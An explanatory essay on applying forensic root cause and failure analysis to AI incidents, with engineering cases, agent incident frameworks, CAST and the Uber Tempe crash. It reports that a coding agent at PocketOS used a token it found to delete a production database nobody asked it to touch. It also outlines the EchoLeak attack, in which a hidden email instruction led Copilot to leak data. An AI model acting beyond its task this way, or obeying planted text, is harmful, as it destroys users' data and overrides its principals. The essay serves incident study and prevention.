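# Root Cause Analysis and Failure Analysis for AI Incidents: What Transfers from Forensic Engineering and What Fails When Logs Are Incomplete

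## What are root cause analysis and failure analysis?

After an AI system causes harm, an investigator has to find out which part failed and why the people and machinery around it did not prevent the harm. Engineers have asked the same two questions about collapsed bridges and crashed vehicles since the early railways. Failure analysis is the investigation of how and why one component failed. Root cause analysis is the investigation of how the whole system failed, including the people who ran it and the organisation they worked for. Both belong to forensic engineering, the investigation of failures that may end in a civil or criminal court.

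In an invented case, a retailer's AI agent refunds £9,000 to a stranger. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Its core is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, here a customer's message, into an output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. The scaffold is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and filters its output. The context window is all the text and data the model had when it produced a particular output. A log is a stored, timestamped record of the system's inputs, outputs, actions and settings. In failure analysis, an investigator picks one of these parts and asks how it went wrong. The model may have misread the request, or the scaffold may have put another customer's account number into the context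 window. In root cause analysis, the investigator also asks why the retailer let software pay out that much money with nobody checking.

Forensic engineers usually start from physical evidence rather than software. In response to early railway accidents, they developed tensile testing, in which they pull a sample until it breaks, and fractography, the study of broken surfaces. Insurers now hire them to establish liability, and manufacturers hire them to find out why a product fails early in its life. Sarah Hainsworth notes in *Critical Assessment*, a review of forensic metallurgy, that "forensic" strictly means for use in a court of law, but that engineers also use the word for many analyses that never reach court. A court wants to know who is responsible, while a manufacturer wants to know what to change, so the same evidence may be much more useful to one than to the other.

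### One cracked connector

A road accident that Hainsworth and Peter Lewis described in *Engineering Failure Analysis* in 2006 shows both levels on a small scale. A van leaked diesel onto a road. Diesel spreads into a thin oily film that is hard for drivers to see and about as slippery as black ice. A following car skidded on it and hit an oncoming lorry, seriously injuring the car's driver. The diesel had leaked because an injection-moulded nylon connector in the van's fuel pipe had broken.

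The failure analysis began with the broken surface under a scanning electron microscope. Most of the surface was brittle, which is odd for nylon, a tough material that normally stretches before it breaks. It also had striations, fine lines that a crack leaves as it advances in stages, so the connector had cracked gradually. There were traces of sulphur, an element absent from nylon but present in the sulphuric acid in a vehicle's battery. Acid speeds up hydrolysis, a reaction in which water cuts the plastic's long chain molecules. A part under both tension and chemical attack can crack at loads it would otherwise carry for years, which engineers call stress corrosion cracking. A small leak of battery acid would have been enough to start the crack, which then took about seven days to cross the pipe. Fuel began to escape once the crack reached the inside.

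That fully answers how the connector failed, but it leaves most of the accident unexplained. Why was the battery leaking, and who had last serviced it? Why did the fuel pipe run where acid could reach it, when chemists had long known that strong acids crack nylon? Did other vans have the same layout? Should the driver have noticed? Diesel escaped only after the crack had broken through, so fuel could have been visible on the ground for only part of the crack's seven-day life. Some writers on the case argue that the driver had ample warning, but they count all seven days. The van driver's insurers admitted liability and the injured woman received compensation. That kind of admission settles who pays, but it can leave the design question unanswered.

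The inquiry into the fuel depot at Buncefield in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in 2005 and the vapour exploded, is a better example of one that pursued the wider questions. The Open University, drawing on a 2011 report by Britain's safety regulator, teaches the case as one of management failings beneath the immediate ones, which laboratory tests on the site's valves and gauges would not have revealed. Independent auditors had examined the depot's procedures for filling tanks, yet the procedures were deficient and staff did not follow them properly. Three pipelines fed the site, and for two of them control room staff had little control over when fuel arrived or how fast. Throughput had risen, and head office supplied too little engineering support.

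In practice, the boundary between the two levels is less clear than these cases suggest. For an ordinary metallurgical failure analysis, Hainsworth lists questions about whether the part met its specification when new and whether it had manufacturing flaws. Hainsworth also lists questions that an analyst cannot answer from the specimen alone, about whether the design suited the loads, temperatures and chemicals of real service, and whether people maintained, inspected and used the part correctly.

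Usage of these terms varies. Some engineering textbooks define failure analysis as the entire inquiry, which should uncover the proximate cause and then the root cause, so root cause analysis is its last stage rather than a separate, wider investigation. Hainsworth sometimes uses "root cause" for the physical mechanism alone (overload, fatigue, corrosion or wear). Volume 11 of the *ASM Handbook*, a standard reference for metallurgists, also uses "defect" in different senses. In one place it means a physical imperfection that analysis can show caused the failure, while in a section on product liability it also covers faults of design and even marketing. Readers of an accident report therefore need to check whether "root cause" means a mechanism or a management decision. (It is also disputed whether a complex accident has a root cause at all.) Dividing the work by scope, into analysis of one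 component and analysis of the whole system, avoids most of the confusion.

### How an investigation proceeds

Investigators in different fields follow much the same steps in the same order. They secure the scene, preserve evidence, build a timeline, form competing hypotheses, test them and report their findings.

STRUCTURE magazine, a trade publication for structural engineers, advises investigators to make the site safe first, since a partly collapsed building may keep collapsing, and then to turn to evidence that will soon disappear, such as snow on a failed roof. The weight of the snow can indicate whether the roof faced an unforeseen load or the designer or builder made a mistake, but the snow is gone in a few days. Investigators then take samples from both failed and intact members so they can compare them. They interview witnesses as early as they can and collect drawings, calculations,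 inspection reports and correspondence. Hainsworth warns that careless handling can leave marks on a fracture surface that have nothing to do with the fracture.

The timeline matters because few major failures consist of a single break, according to TWI, a British research organisation that specialises in welding. A poorly designed weld may lead to a defect during fabrication that then grows for years before the final fracture. One steam vessel burst at its ordinary working pressure of 120 pounds per square inch, though it was designed for 150. The crack responsible had been in a weld since manufacture, but it was so small that the vessel passed its pressure test at the factory. It began to leak eighteen months before the rupture. The inspection code required the crack to be cut out, but a repairer welded over it, and the vessel went back into service without a new pressure test. An investigator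 who looked only at the fracture would blame the original weld, but the timeline shows that someone could have prevented the accident during the repair.

A broken part found at the scene of a crash may have caused the crash or been broken by it. The textbook chapter *Component Failure in Road Traffic Accidents* says the usual reason for examining such a part is to establish which happened. If the part broke first and sent the vehicle out of control, suspicion falls on whoever made or maintained it rather than on the driver, the road or the weather. A forensic engineering course at TU Delft in the Netherlands makes the same point with a broken car wheel, which may have sent the car into a tree or been broken by the tree after a steering error.

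Robert Stephenson, the engineer of the Dee bridge at Chester, relied on this ambiguity in 1847, when a girder broke under a train and five people died. He argued that the train had derailed and struck the girder. Eyewitnesses said the girder had broken first, and that the locomotive was still on the rails at the far side. Captain Simmons of the Royal Engineers, who investigated for the new Railway Inspectorate, used physical evidence to decide between these accounts. He examined the pieces and found that the girder had broken in two places, first at the centre. He then had a locomotive driven over the girders still standing and watched them sag several inches. Stephenson had added wrought-iron bars to strengthen the cast iron but had anchored them to the girders themselves, so the bars moved when the girders bent. Simmons concluded that the design was at fault, and the inquest jury agreed.

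Not every case allows such a test. According to STRUCTURE magazine, when engineers lack a figure they need, such as the strength of a column that no longer exists, they run the calculation with a probable low value and again with a probable high one. If the roof collapses in both calculations, the missing figure does not matter. The magazine also warns that investigators often assume a failure has the same cause as the last one they worked on and leave other scenarios unexamined.

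An investigator may report that a failure had one cause, that several causes combined, or that the cause is unknown. For example, if a part fractured and its design, material and installation were all sound, but nobody knows how its owner used it, an honest investigator may have to report the cause as unknown.

### Fault trees and FMEA

A fault tree is a diagram that works backward from a harmful event through the combinations of causes that could produce it. The smallest useful one has three boxes. For the van, the top box holds the event "connector cracks through". Stress corrosion cracking needs both a particular chemical environment and tension in the material, so an AND gate joins the top box to two boxes below it, "acid reaches the nylon" and "the nylon is under tension". Each lower box can have boxes of its own. Acid might reach the nylon because the battery casing leaks or because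 a mechanic spills some. Either is enough, so the analyst joins these causes with an OR gate.

If two causes A and B are independent, the event above an AND gate has probability P(A) × P(B), and the event above an OR gate has probability P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). Suppose, with made-up figures, that acid reaches the connector in one van in 1,000 each year, and that one connector in five is under enough tension to crack. If these causes are independent, about one van in 5,000 loses its connector each year. But if a slipped bracket both pulls the pipe tight and lowers it towards the battery, the two causes tend to occur together, and the product underestimates the probability, perhaps by a large factor.

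After an accident, the diagram is useful even without numbers. The top event has already happened, so the investigator works down the branches and crosses off those the evidence excludes. Sulphur on the fracture surface confirms the acid box, but it doesn't show whether the acid came from the leaking casing or the careless mechanic. To determine that, the investigator would have to examine the battery and the service records.

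Failure analysis is different from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), though people often confuse the two because their names are similar. FMEA is a table that engineers usually draw up before any accident, while they can still change the design. Each row covers one failure mode, a particular way in which a component can fail, and the columns record its possible causes, its effects and its priority, which analysts commonly score numerically. The United States military set out a procedure of this kind in 1949, and NASA's contractors and the civil aviation and car industries later adopted it.

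A common teaching example is a rubber sealing ring in an aircraft's brakes. The failure mode is a leak from one hydraulic channel into another. Gradual deformation of the ring or damage during assembly could cause it. The table then lists the effects at each higher level: pressure drops in the main brake hose, the left wheel does not brake, and the aircraft slows poorly after landing and drifts sideways, with a risk of collision. Another column lists how the crew would find out, here from a low-pressure warning on the flight computer. The last column lists the remedy, such as a second, independent brake channel.

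An FMEA starts with a part and traces the consequences of its failure, while a fault tree starts with a harmful event and works back to the parts that could cause it. Analysts doing an FMEA usually consider one failure at a time and assume everything else is working normally, so they can miss an accident that needs two simultaneous faults. A fault tree handles combinations well but covers only the harmful event its author thought to put at the top. Neither method is failure analysis in the sense of investigating a particular broken part, though investigators often check the old FMEA to see whether anyone had foreseen what happened.

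### What the method relies on

Most of the work described so far depends on having an artefact to examine, a failure that investigators can repeat, and known failure rates. How much of the method an investigator can use on an AI system depends on how well each of these conditions holds for that system.

The artefact in the van case was a piece of nylon a few centimetres long. It kept its striations and its sulphur after the crash, and an expert for the other side could examine the same piece under another microscope. But even good physical evidence may not establish the cause. Five of the very large steel bolts in London's Leadenhall Building failed over a period of time, and the project's engineers attributed the failures to hydrogen, which can make hard steel brittle. Hainsworth cautions that other mechanisms produce fractures that look the same, and that at the time of writing no technique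 could detect atomic hydrogen on a broken metal surface. The bolt can narrow the possible causes, but an investigator who suspects hydrogen also needs records to argue from the type of steel, the load and the history of the part.

Investigators show that a plausible mechanism is real by reproducing the failure. Simmons had his locomotive, and anyone who doubted the account of the fuel pipe could put an intact connector under tension and add acid. When a fault will not recur, the investigation tends to stall. Maintenance technicians write "no fault found" on equipment that works properly on the bench, and much of it comes back later with the same complaint. Hainsworth retells a story from Ken Reynolds of The Open University about a pipe mill in the English Midlands, where pipes cracked during manufacture on some days and not on others. The best guess of the eminent metallurgists who examined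 them was that the alloying elements had settled while the pipes stood on end in storage. Then one rainy evening Reynolds took a short cut through the plant and found a worker frying bacon on a shovel at the open furnace door. The draught had left the pipe ends too cool. The story has probably been polished, but the fault it describes was repeatable for anyone who knew that the open door caused it.

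A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as per operating hour. The figures in a fault tree and much of the ranking in an FMEA come from such rates. Engineers can measure them because they have many copies of nearly the same part, doing nearly the same job and ageing in a familiar pattern of early failures, a long quiet period, and a rise in failures as the parts wear out. This similarity also lets a finding about one part count as evidence about others. In 2000 a rail at Hatfield, north of London, broke into more than 300 pieces over about 35 metres because the repeated load of passing wheels had caused fatigue cracks. Inspectors then searched the rest of the British network for similar damage and found about 2,000 more sites with potentially dangerous cracks. They knew what to look for because the other rails were made of much the same steel and carried much the same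 wheels, conditions that would still hold the following year.

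## How do the two levels divide an AI investigation?

Suppose the retailer whose agent refunded £9,000 to a stranger hires an investigator. Failure analysis can start with any of six parts: the model, the system prompt, the retrieval store, the tools and their permissions, the filters, and any human reviewer. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer places in the context window ahead of each customer's message. The retrieval store holds documents, such as refund policies and order records, from which the scaffold fetches passages for the model. Tools and their permissions determine what the agent can do, including which accounts it can pay and how much. Filters block certain inputs or outputs, and a human reviewer may have to approve some payments.

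The investigator can test each part separately, for instance by running the customer's message through the filter again, searching the retrieval store for the stranger's account number, listing every payment the permissions allowed, and asking the reviewer what was on the screen. But all six parts may pass even though the refund went to a stranger. For example, the store may hold two customers with the same name and return both records, as its designers intended. The model then follows its system prompt and picks the most recent order, which is the stranger's. The filter stops only refunds above £10,000, and the reviewer sees only what the filter stops, so neither catches a smaller refund.

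Only a root cause analysis would find that. The investigator would also have to ask why the retailer set the limit at £10,000, whether managers rewarded the support team for clearing refunds quickly, and who decided to release the agent without trying it on customers who share a name. The answers are in meeting minutes, budgets and emails, which an agent's logs do not contain. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates the technical context of an incident, such as user interactions and changes in permissions, from its organisational context, such as approval procedures, documented safeguards and the risks that managers had assumed they could accept. An investigator needs both, and usually has to ask different people for them.

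### A framework for incidents involving agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the technical side a more detailed structure. It borrows from the study of human error in aviation and other industries, where investigators trace an accident back from a person's mistake to the conditions that made it likely. Its framework has three kinds of cause.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and the feedback people gave during training, which may have rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones. They also include the learning methods, which can make a model memorise private data or forget something it needs. The other two factors are the system prompt, which may be too vague, and the scaffold, which may fail to screen out malicious text.

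Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular incident. The task may be ambiguous, conflict with other instructions or allow too little time. A tool may be unavailable, insecure or more powerful than the task requires. Information may be missing, false or planted by an attacker. In a prompt injection, a model follows planted text, such as text in a web page or an email, as if it were an instruction from its user. Ezell and colleagues also describe a support agent that gives customers generic advice when a limit on requests blocks its access to their order histories. Someone who read only the advice would probably blame the model rather than the request limit.

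Cognitive errors are the flaws closest to the harm, and the framework sorts them by the function that went wrong. The worked example is a coding assistant that has to add card payments to a website:

- In an observation error, it overlooks a payment route already present in the code and plans a duplicate.
- In an understanding error, it misses that subscriptions require repeated billing.
- In a decision-making error, it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists.
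- In an action execution error, it writes the code but leaves out the handling of failed payments.

Ezell and colleagues use these terms for visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming a human-like mind behind them. They also treat cognitive errors as products of system and contextual factors. So "the agent misunderstood the request", much like "the nylon cracked", describes what happened at the point of failure but doesn't explain why.

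The boundaries are loose. For example, a reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise filing such a factor wherever it best suggests a remedy. This is sensible for a single investigation, but two investigators could file the same factor differently, which would make any later count of causes across incidents unreliable.

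The most useful part of the framework for an investigator is its list of records, which shows which causes each kind of evidence can be used to test.

| Record | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|
| System prompt | System factors |
| User's prompts, and outside material such as web pages that the agent read | Contextual factors |
| Logs of each scaffold component, including filters | System factors |
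| Reasoning traces, responses and actions, with times and identifiers | All three kinds |
| System documentation, change logs, and artefacts such as the scaffold's code | System factors |
| Version, random seed and other settings, and access to the model itself | All three kinds, mainly through replay |
| Each tool's version, permissions, instructions, stored data, state and errors | Contextual factors |

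Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the less sensitive items, such as the exact version of the model. Developers and deployers would keep the rest and hand it over on request, though some delete logs within weeks. Investigators depend heavily on a few of these records because, apart from a replay, the only evidence for a cognitive error is what the agent wrote and did. Without a reasoning trace, an observation error and an understanding error may look identical, because both end in the same wrong action.

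The framework is weaker on organisations. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model devotes two of its four levels to supervision and organisational influences. Their own list of factors omits both, along with human reviewers. An investigator can use it to find a badly written system prompt, but it won't help them find the deadline that kept anyone from testing the prompt. The framework is mainly a guide to failure analysis that also covers the agent's immediate surroundings.

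### What the public record of EchoLeak left open

Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to users' email. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

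Public advisories support only a short finding under each heading. Copilot's scaffold failed to catch the malicious email coming in and the confidential data going out, but Microsoft has not published the scaffold's design, so outsiders cannot tell which defence was missing or which one failed. The contextual factor was an attacker's message in an inbox that Copilot could read. The wording such a message needed is still poorly understood. The cognitive error may have been that the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user, or the model may have distinguished the two and complied anyway.

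Labelling outside text more clearly might help if the model confused the two sources, but it would do little if the model recognised that the text came from outside and obeyed it anyway. To tell which happened, Ezell and colleagues would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They would also need documentation of the defences before and after the repair. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft removed the weakness or only blocked the attacks it had seen.

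### Working backward from an incident

Exponent (2026), a forensic engineering firm, proposes a sequence for investigating AI failures. Its engineers first preserve evidence and build a timeline, as in any other forensic investigation. They then establish whether the failure is local or widespread, and re-create it under controlled conditions from the preserved data and settings. They work backward from the incident through the model's behaviour, the data that fed it, the software underneath and the setting in which people used it. Exponent sells this service, and its article is partly an advertisement. The article includes no worked case, so readers cannot judge how often the re-creation succeeds. Its examples of where AI fails, such as vehicles, medical devices and power grids, also tend to leave a physical object behind, which a chatbot does not.

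Mylius (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, wanted to analyze incidents at scale instead, so he used language models to infer potential causes from incident reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, he arranged these causes in fault trees. Someone could process hundreds of old incidents this way and see which causes recur. But public incident reports, which databases take mostly from the news, contain little of the evidence needed to rule out branches of a tree. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, attributed this to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. With the developer's records, an investigator could have checked something more specific, such as whether the instructions to human raters had produced biased feedback. A language model can suggest that cause,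 but can't confirm it from the news stories alone.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live records its customers depend on, on 24 April 2026. The founder and the hosting company, Railway, both published statements, which are better evidence than the press coverage. Cursor, a separate firm, made the agent, but a report by the television station 6abc, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, attributed it to Railway. A fault tree built from that report would have put the agent in the wrong company.

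The founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about thirty hours after the deletion. He says the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands to Railway. It then sent a single command to delete a volume that held the production data. This all took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

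Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reported that the company later recovered everything. The two statements match on the delete command and the token but differ on the backups and on how much control Railway gave its customers.

A failure analysis of the model starts from the fact that nobody asked for a deletion. When Crane questioned the agent, it apologized and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence because the agent wrote it after the event. If that account is accurate, the failure would count under the framework of Ezell and colleagues as an understanding error, followed by the decision-making error of acting without checking.

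Crane holds that the agent broke a system prompt rule against destructive operations. But the rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program for managing versions of code, and the delete command sent to Railway was not a git command. The agent may have ignored the rule's obvious purpose, or the rule may have failed to cover this kind of command. PocketOS apparently also had a project rule against guessing, which makes the first explanation more plausible. The complete prompt, as the model received it, would help settle the question.

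Neither statement explains how the agent got the production volume's identifier, which a job in staging should not have needed. The activity log would show which file or reply put the identifier into the context window. That might be the most useful finding of the failure analysis, because it would show where staging and production were connected.

The token worked as Railway had built it. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. He complains that every Railway token has unlimited authority. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the page for creating them did not make this option obvious and that the easiest path granted too much power. Either way, PocketOS held a token that was far too powerful, but Railway would have to build restricted tokens if Crane is right and redesign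 the page if Abdelwahab is.

Crane could see only that Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept disaster-recovery copies at another site, and the delete command had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. An investigator who relied only on Crane's post would have recorded a permanent loss. With more time, an investigator would ask why Railway, by Crane's account, could not tell a customer for over thirty hours whether his data still existed.

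At the system level, the harm needed four things together. The agent sent the command, the token authorised it, Railway carried it out at once, and PocketOS had no recent copy that it could restore on its own. A fault tree would place these under an AND gate. If any one had been absent, the rental businesses would probably have had a normal Saturday. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the command the agent used had no such delay because automated scripts had long relied on its immediate effect.

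Each party emphasizes different causes. Crane calls the accident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a failure of backup design, and says less about keeping a token in a readable file or relying on one company for both data and backups. Abdelwahab admits that Railway was responsible for the missing delay, but focuses on how the agent bypassed the protections Railway had built. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote, and Railway had other customers to reassure.

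### Harm with every part working

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, would say that there is no useful answer to which of the four was the root cause. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as set out in its requirements. By this definition, software that meets its specification has not failed, even if the result is a disaster. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was written to switch off the descent engines when it received a signal from the landing legs. The lander was probably lost in 1999 because the legs sent that signal while it was still in the air.

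By this standard, little at PocketOS failed. Railway's software checked a valid token and carried out a valid command. The customer's backups became unavailable along with the volume, as the documentation warned. Whether the model failed is harder to decide. Leveson points out that where nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, no behaviour counts as a failure. An analyst can check a nylon connector against its specification, but a general-purpose model has a system prompt, some published intentions and whatever its user supposed it would do. The investigator may therefore have to argue about what the model was for before deciding whether it failed.

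Leveson's other objection is that investigators stop asking why for reasons that have little to do with the accident. Any event at the start of a causal chain has causes of its own, but investigators may stop there because they have reached a familiar explanation, something they know how to fix, or a cause that doesn't embarrass anyone important. They may also have run out of information. Leveson cites the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that inquiries so often end with an operator's mistake because it is difficult to trace causes back through a human being. Tracing causes back through a model is difficult too, which makes "the AI went rogue" an equally convenient place to stop.

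People can die when an investigation stops at the wrong point. In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot managed to land. Government investigators and engineers at a subcontractor recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and set out to prevent handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

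A defender of root cause analysis could accept all of that, because the investigators at Windsor had found the design flaw and the manufacturer chose a more comfortable cause. Leveson's account of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India is harder to answer. Officials blamed a worker who had washed out a pipe without a safety disc in place. But the plant had also turned off its refrigeration to save money, raised the threshold of its temperature alarm to match the warmer tanks, halved its maintenance and operating staff, and installed gas-neutralising equipment too small for a large release. Leveson concludes that if this mistake had not set off the disaster, another would have. There seems to be little to gain from picking one of these as the root cause.

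Some reporting forms still ask people to choose whether an AI system was the direct cause of an incident or a contributing factor. Sidhu and colleagues describe one such form from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. By that definition, all four conditions at PocketOS were contributing factors, including the agent's command.

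Leveson's alternative is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The analyst names the hazard, states the constraint that should have prevented it, and asks why the people and machinery responsible did not enforce that constraint. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare slides, lists four things to identify for each person or machine: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances, and the misunderstanding of the situation that led it to act that way.

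The slides apply this to Comair Flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. They list "None" under physical failures. The aircraft worked, but the runway was too short for it. The crew believed they were on runway 22 when they were on 26. Construction had changed the taxi route, and their chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but the airline's procedures did not pass it on to the crew, and the controllers left local notices out of their recorded broadcast. One controller was doing two jobs because the instruction to staff them separately was only verbal and local managers took it as a preference. A finding of "pilot error" would have been true, but it would not have corrected the chart for the next crew.

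The same questions fit PocketOS. The constraint might be that nobody can destroy live data beyond quick recovery unless its owner has decided to.

| Who or what | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Keep to the staging task | Sent the delete command | Deletion would affect staging only, according to its later apology |
| Cursor | Stop destructive commands, as its documentation said it could | Let the command run | Not covered in either statement |
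| PocketOS | Limit the credentials an agent could reach | Left the token in a readable file | The token managed domains only |
| Railway | Make deletions reversible | Deleted at once | Whoever sent a command knew what it would do |

The gap in Cursor's row is an obvious place for an investigator to look next, and one who only traced the chain of events from the token to the deletion could easily have missed it.

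An analyst using CAST still has to decide where to stop. The slides advise adding a party whenever the analyst needs it to explain an inadequate control already on the list. For Comair, that leads through the chart publisher and the airport to several offices of the federal regulator, and an analyst could have continued to the lawmakers who set the regulator's budget. CAST also doesn't assign blame, which the slides leave to the courts, so it is more useful to an engineer who wants to prevent a repetition than to an insurer who has to decide who pays.

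Mylius has since moved toward Leveson's approach. A year after the fault trees, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA, CAST's counterpart for finding hazards before an accident, to the most advanced AI systems.

### What happened in hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American healthcare organisations, has required root cause analysis after serious incidents since 1995, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*. The best-known assessment is a 2017 review of 302 such analyses by Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues. According to *It's time to step it up*, most of the solutions that hospital teams proposed were training, process changes and reinforcement of existing policy. Safety specialists call these measures weak because they depend on people remembering and complying. Kellogg and colleagues also found that several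 kinds of event kept recurring after the hospital had analysed them.

Farhad Peerally and colleagues argued in the same year that the name "root cause analysis" is harmful because it encourages teams to look for a single cause. They also criticised hospitals for analysing each incident separately and internally, so lessons seldom reached equipment makers or other hospitals with the same problem. An AI customer is in a similar position. PocketOS, for example, could change its own habits after April, but only Railway could change the delete command.

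This evidence does not show that the method is useless. Kellogg and colleagues measured what teams recommended, and no comparison group shows how many patients would have been harmed without the analyses. *It's time to step it up* also reports that teams were hurried and lacked safety training. The problem could be those conditions or the idea of a root cause, and each would need a different remedy.

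The National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, had already responded to complaints like these in its 2015 guidelines, *RCA2*, where the second A stands for "actions". The guidelines keep the investigation but judge it by the actions that follow. They rank remedies by how little they rely on memory and vigilance, with redesigned equipment near the top, checklists and extra staff in the middle, and training and new policies at the bottom. Each review should produce at least one remedy from the top two groups and a way to measure whether it worked. However, *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, from 2026, notes that researchers still question whether root cause analysis prevents recurrence.

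The ranking is a useful check on AI investigations because weak remedies are tempting. Adding a line to a system prompt telling an agent never to delete data is as weak as putting up a reminder on a staffroom wall. Retraining is harder to place. A later Exponent article on corrective action (2026) lists repairing and retraining the model first, ahead of changes to procedures and oversight. The effects of retraining don't fade with time, as those of staff training may, and a developer can update every copy of the model at once, so retraining probably belongs higher in the ranking than a training course for nurses. But it can have side effects. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which small edits to a model worsened its performance on several unrelated tests. Railway chose a remedy from the top of the ranking when it gave the delete command the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard, which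 protects customers whether an agent or an engineer makes the mistake.

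## What did investigators of automated-vehicle crashes establish?

Automated-vehicle crashes are the AI incidents most like those that forensic engineers ordinarily investigate. Investigators can examine the damaged car and return to the crash site, and the car's computers usually record what its sensors detected. Investigators have therefore been able to study both individual components and the whole system, though after the 2023 Cruise crash two firms divided the work and left a gap between their investigations.

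### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB spent twenty months on the investigation.

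Uber's system recorded what its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected, how the software labelled each object, and the path it predicted for each one. Other cameras filmed the road and the operator. Volvo's own modules kept 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact, and investigators confirmed that this data matched Uber's figures for the car's motion. They found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the driving system had reported no faults.

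The recording shows what the software made of the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
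| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object that had never moved. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was. So for more than four seconds it tracked the woman crossing the road without predicting that she would cross.

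The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, so it had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator at the start of that second. When the second was up, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gently, as it did in this crash 0.2 seconds before impact.

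The logged speeds allow a rough check on the software's conclusion that the car could not stop in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and had about 22 metres to go. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, here about 8.4 metres per second squared. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7, while police tests at the site showed that the car could reach about 9. Brakes take time to build up force, so a complete stop was unlikely, but harder braking would still have reduced the impact speed of 39 mph.

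The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet connected to the driving system. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The camera facing her showed she had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds.

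The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time. She appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video showed. Police posted an officer with a bicycle at the roadside, and a colleague driving slowly towards the spot could see the officer from 637 feet away. That driver knew where to look, so the figure is an upper limit, and the NTSB's estimate is more cautious.

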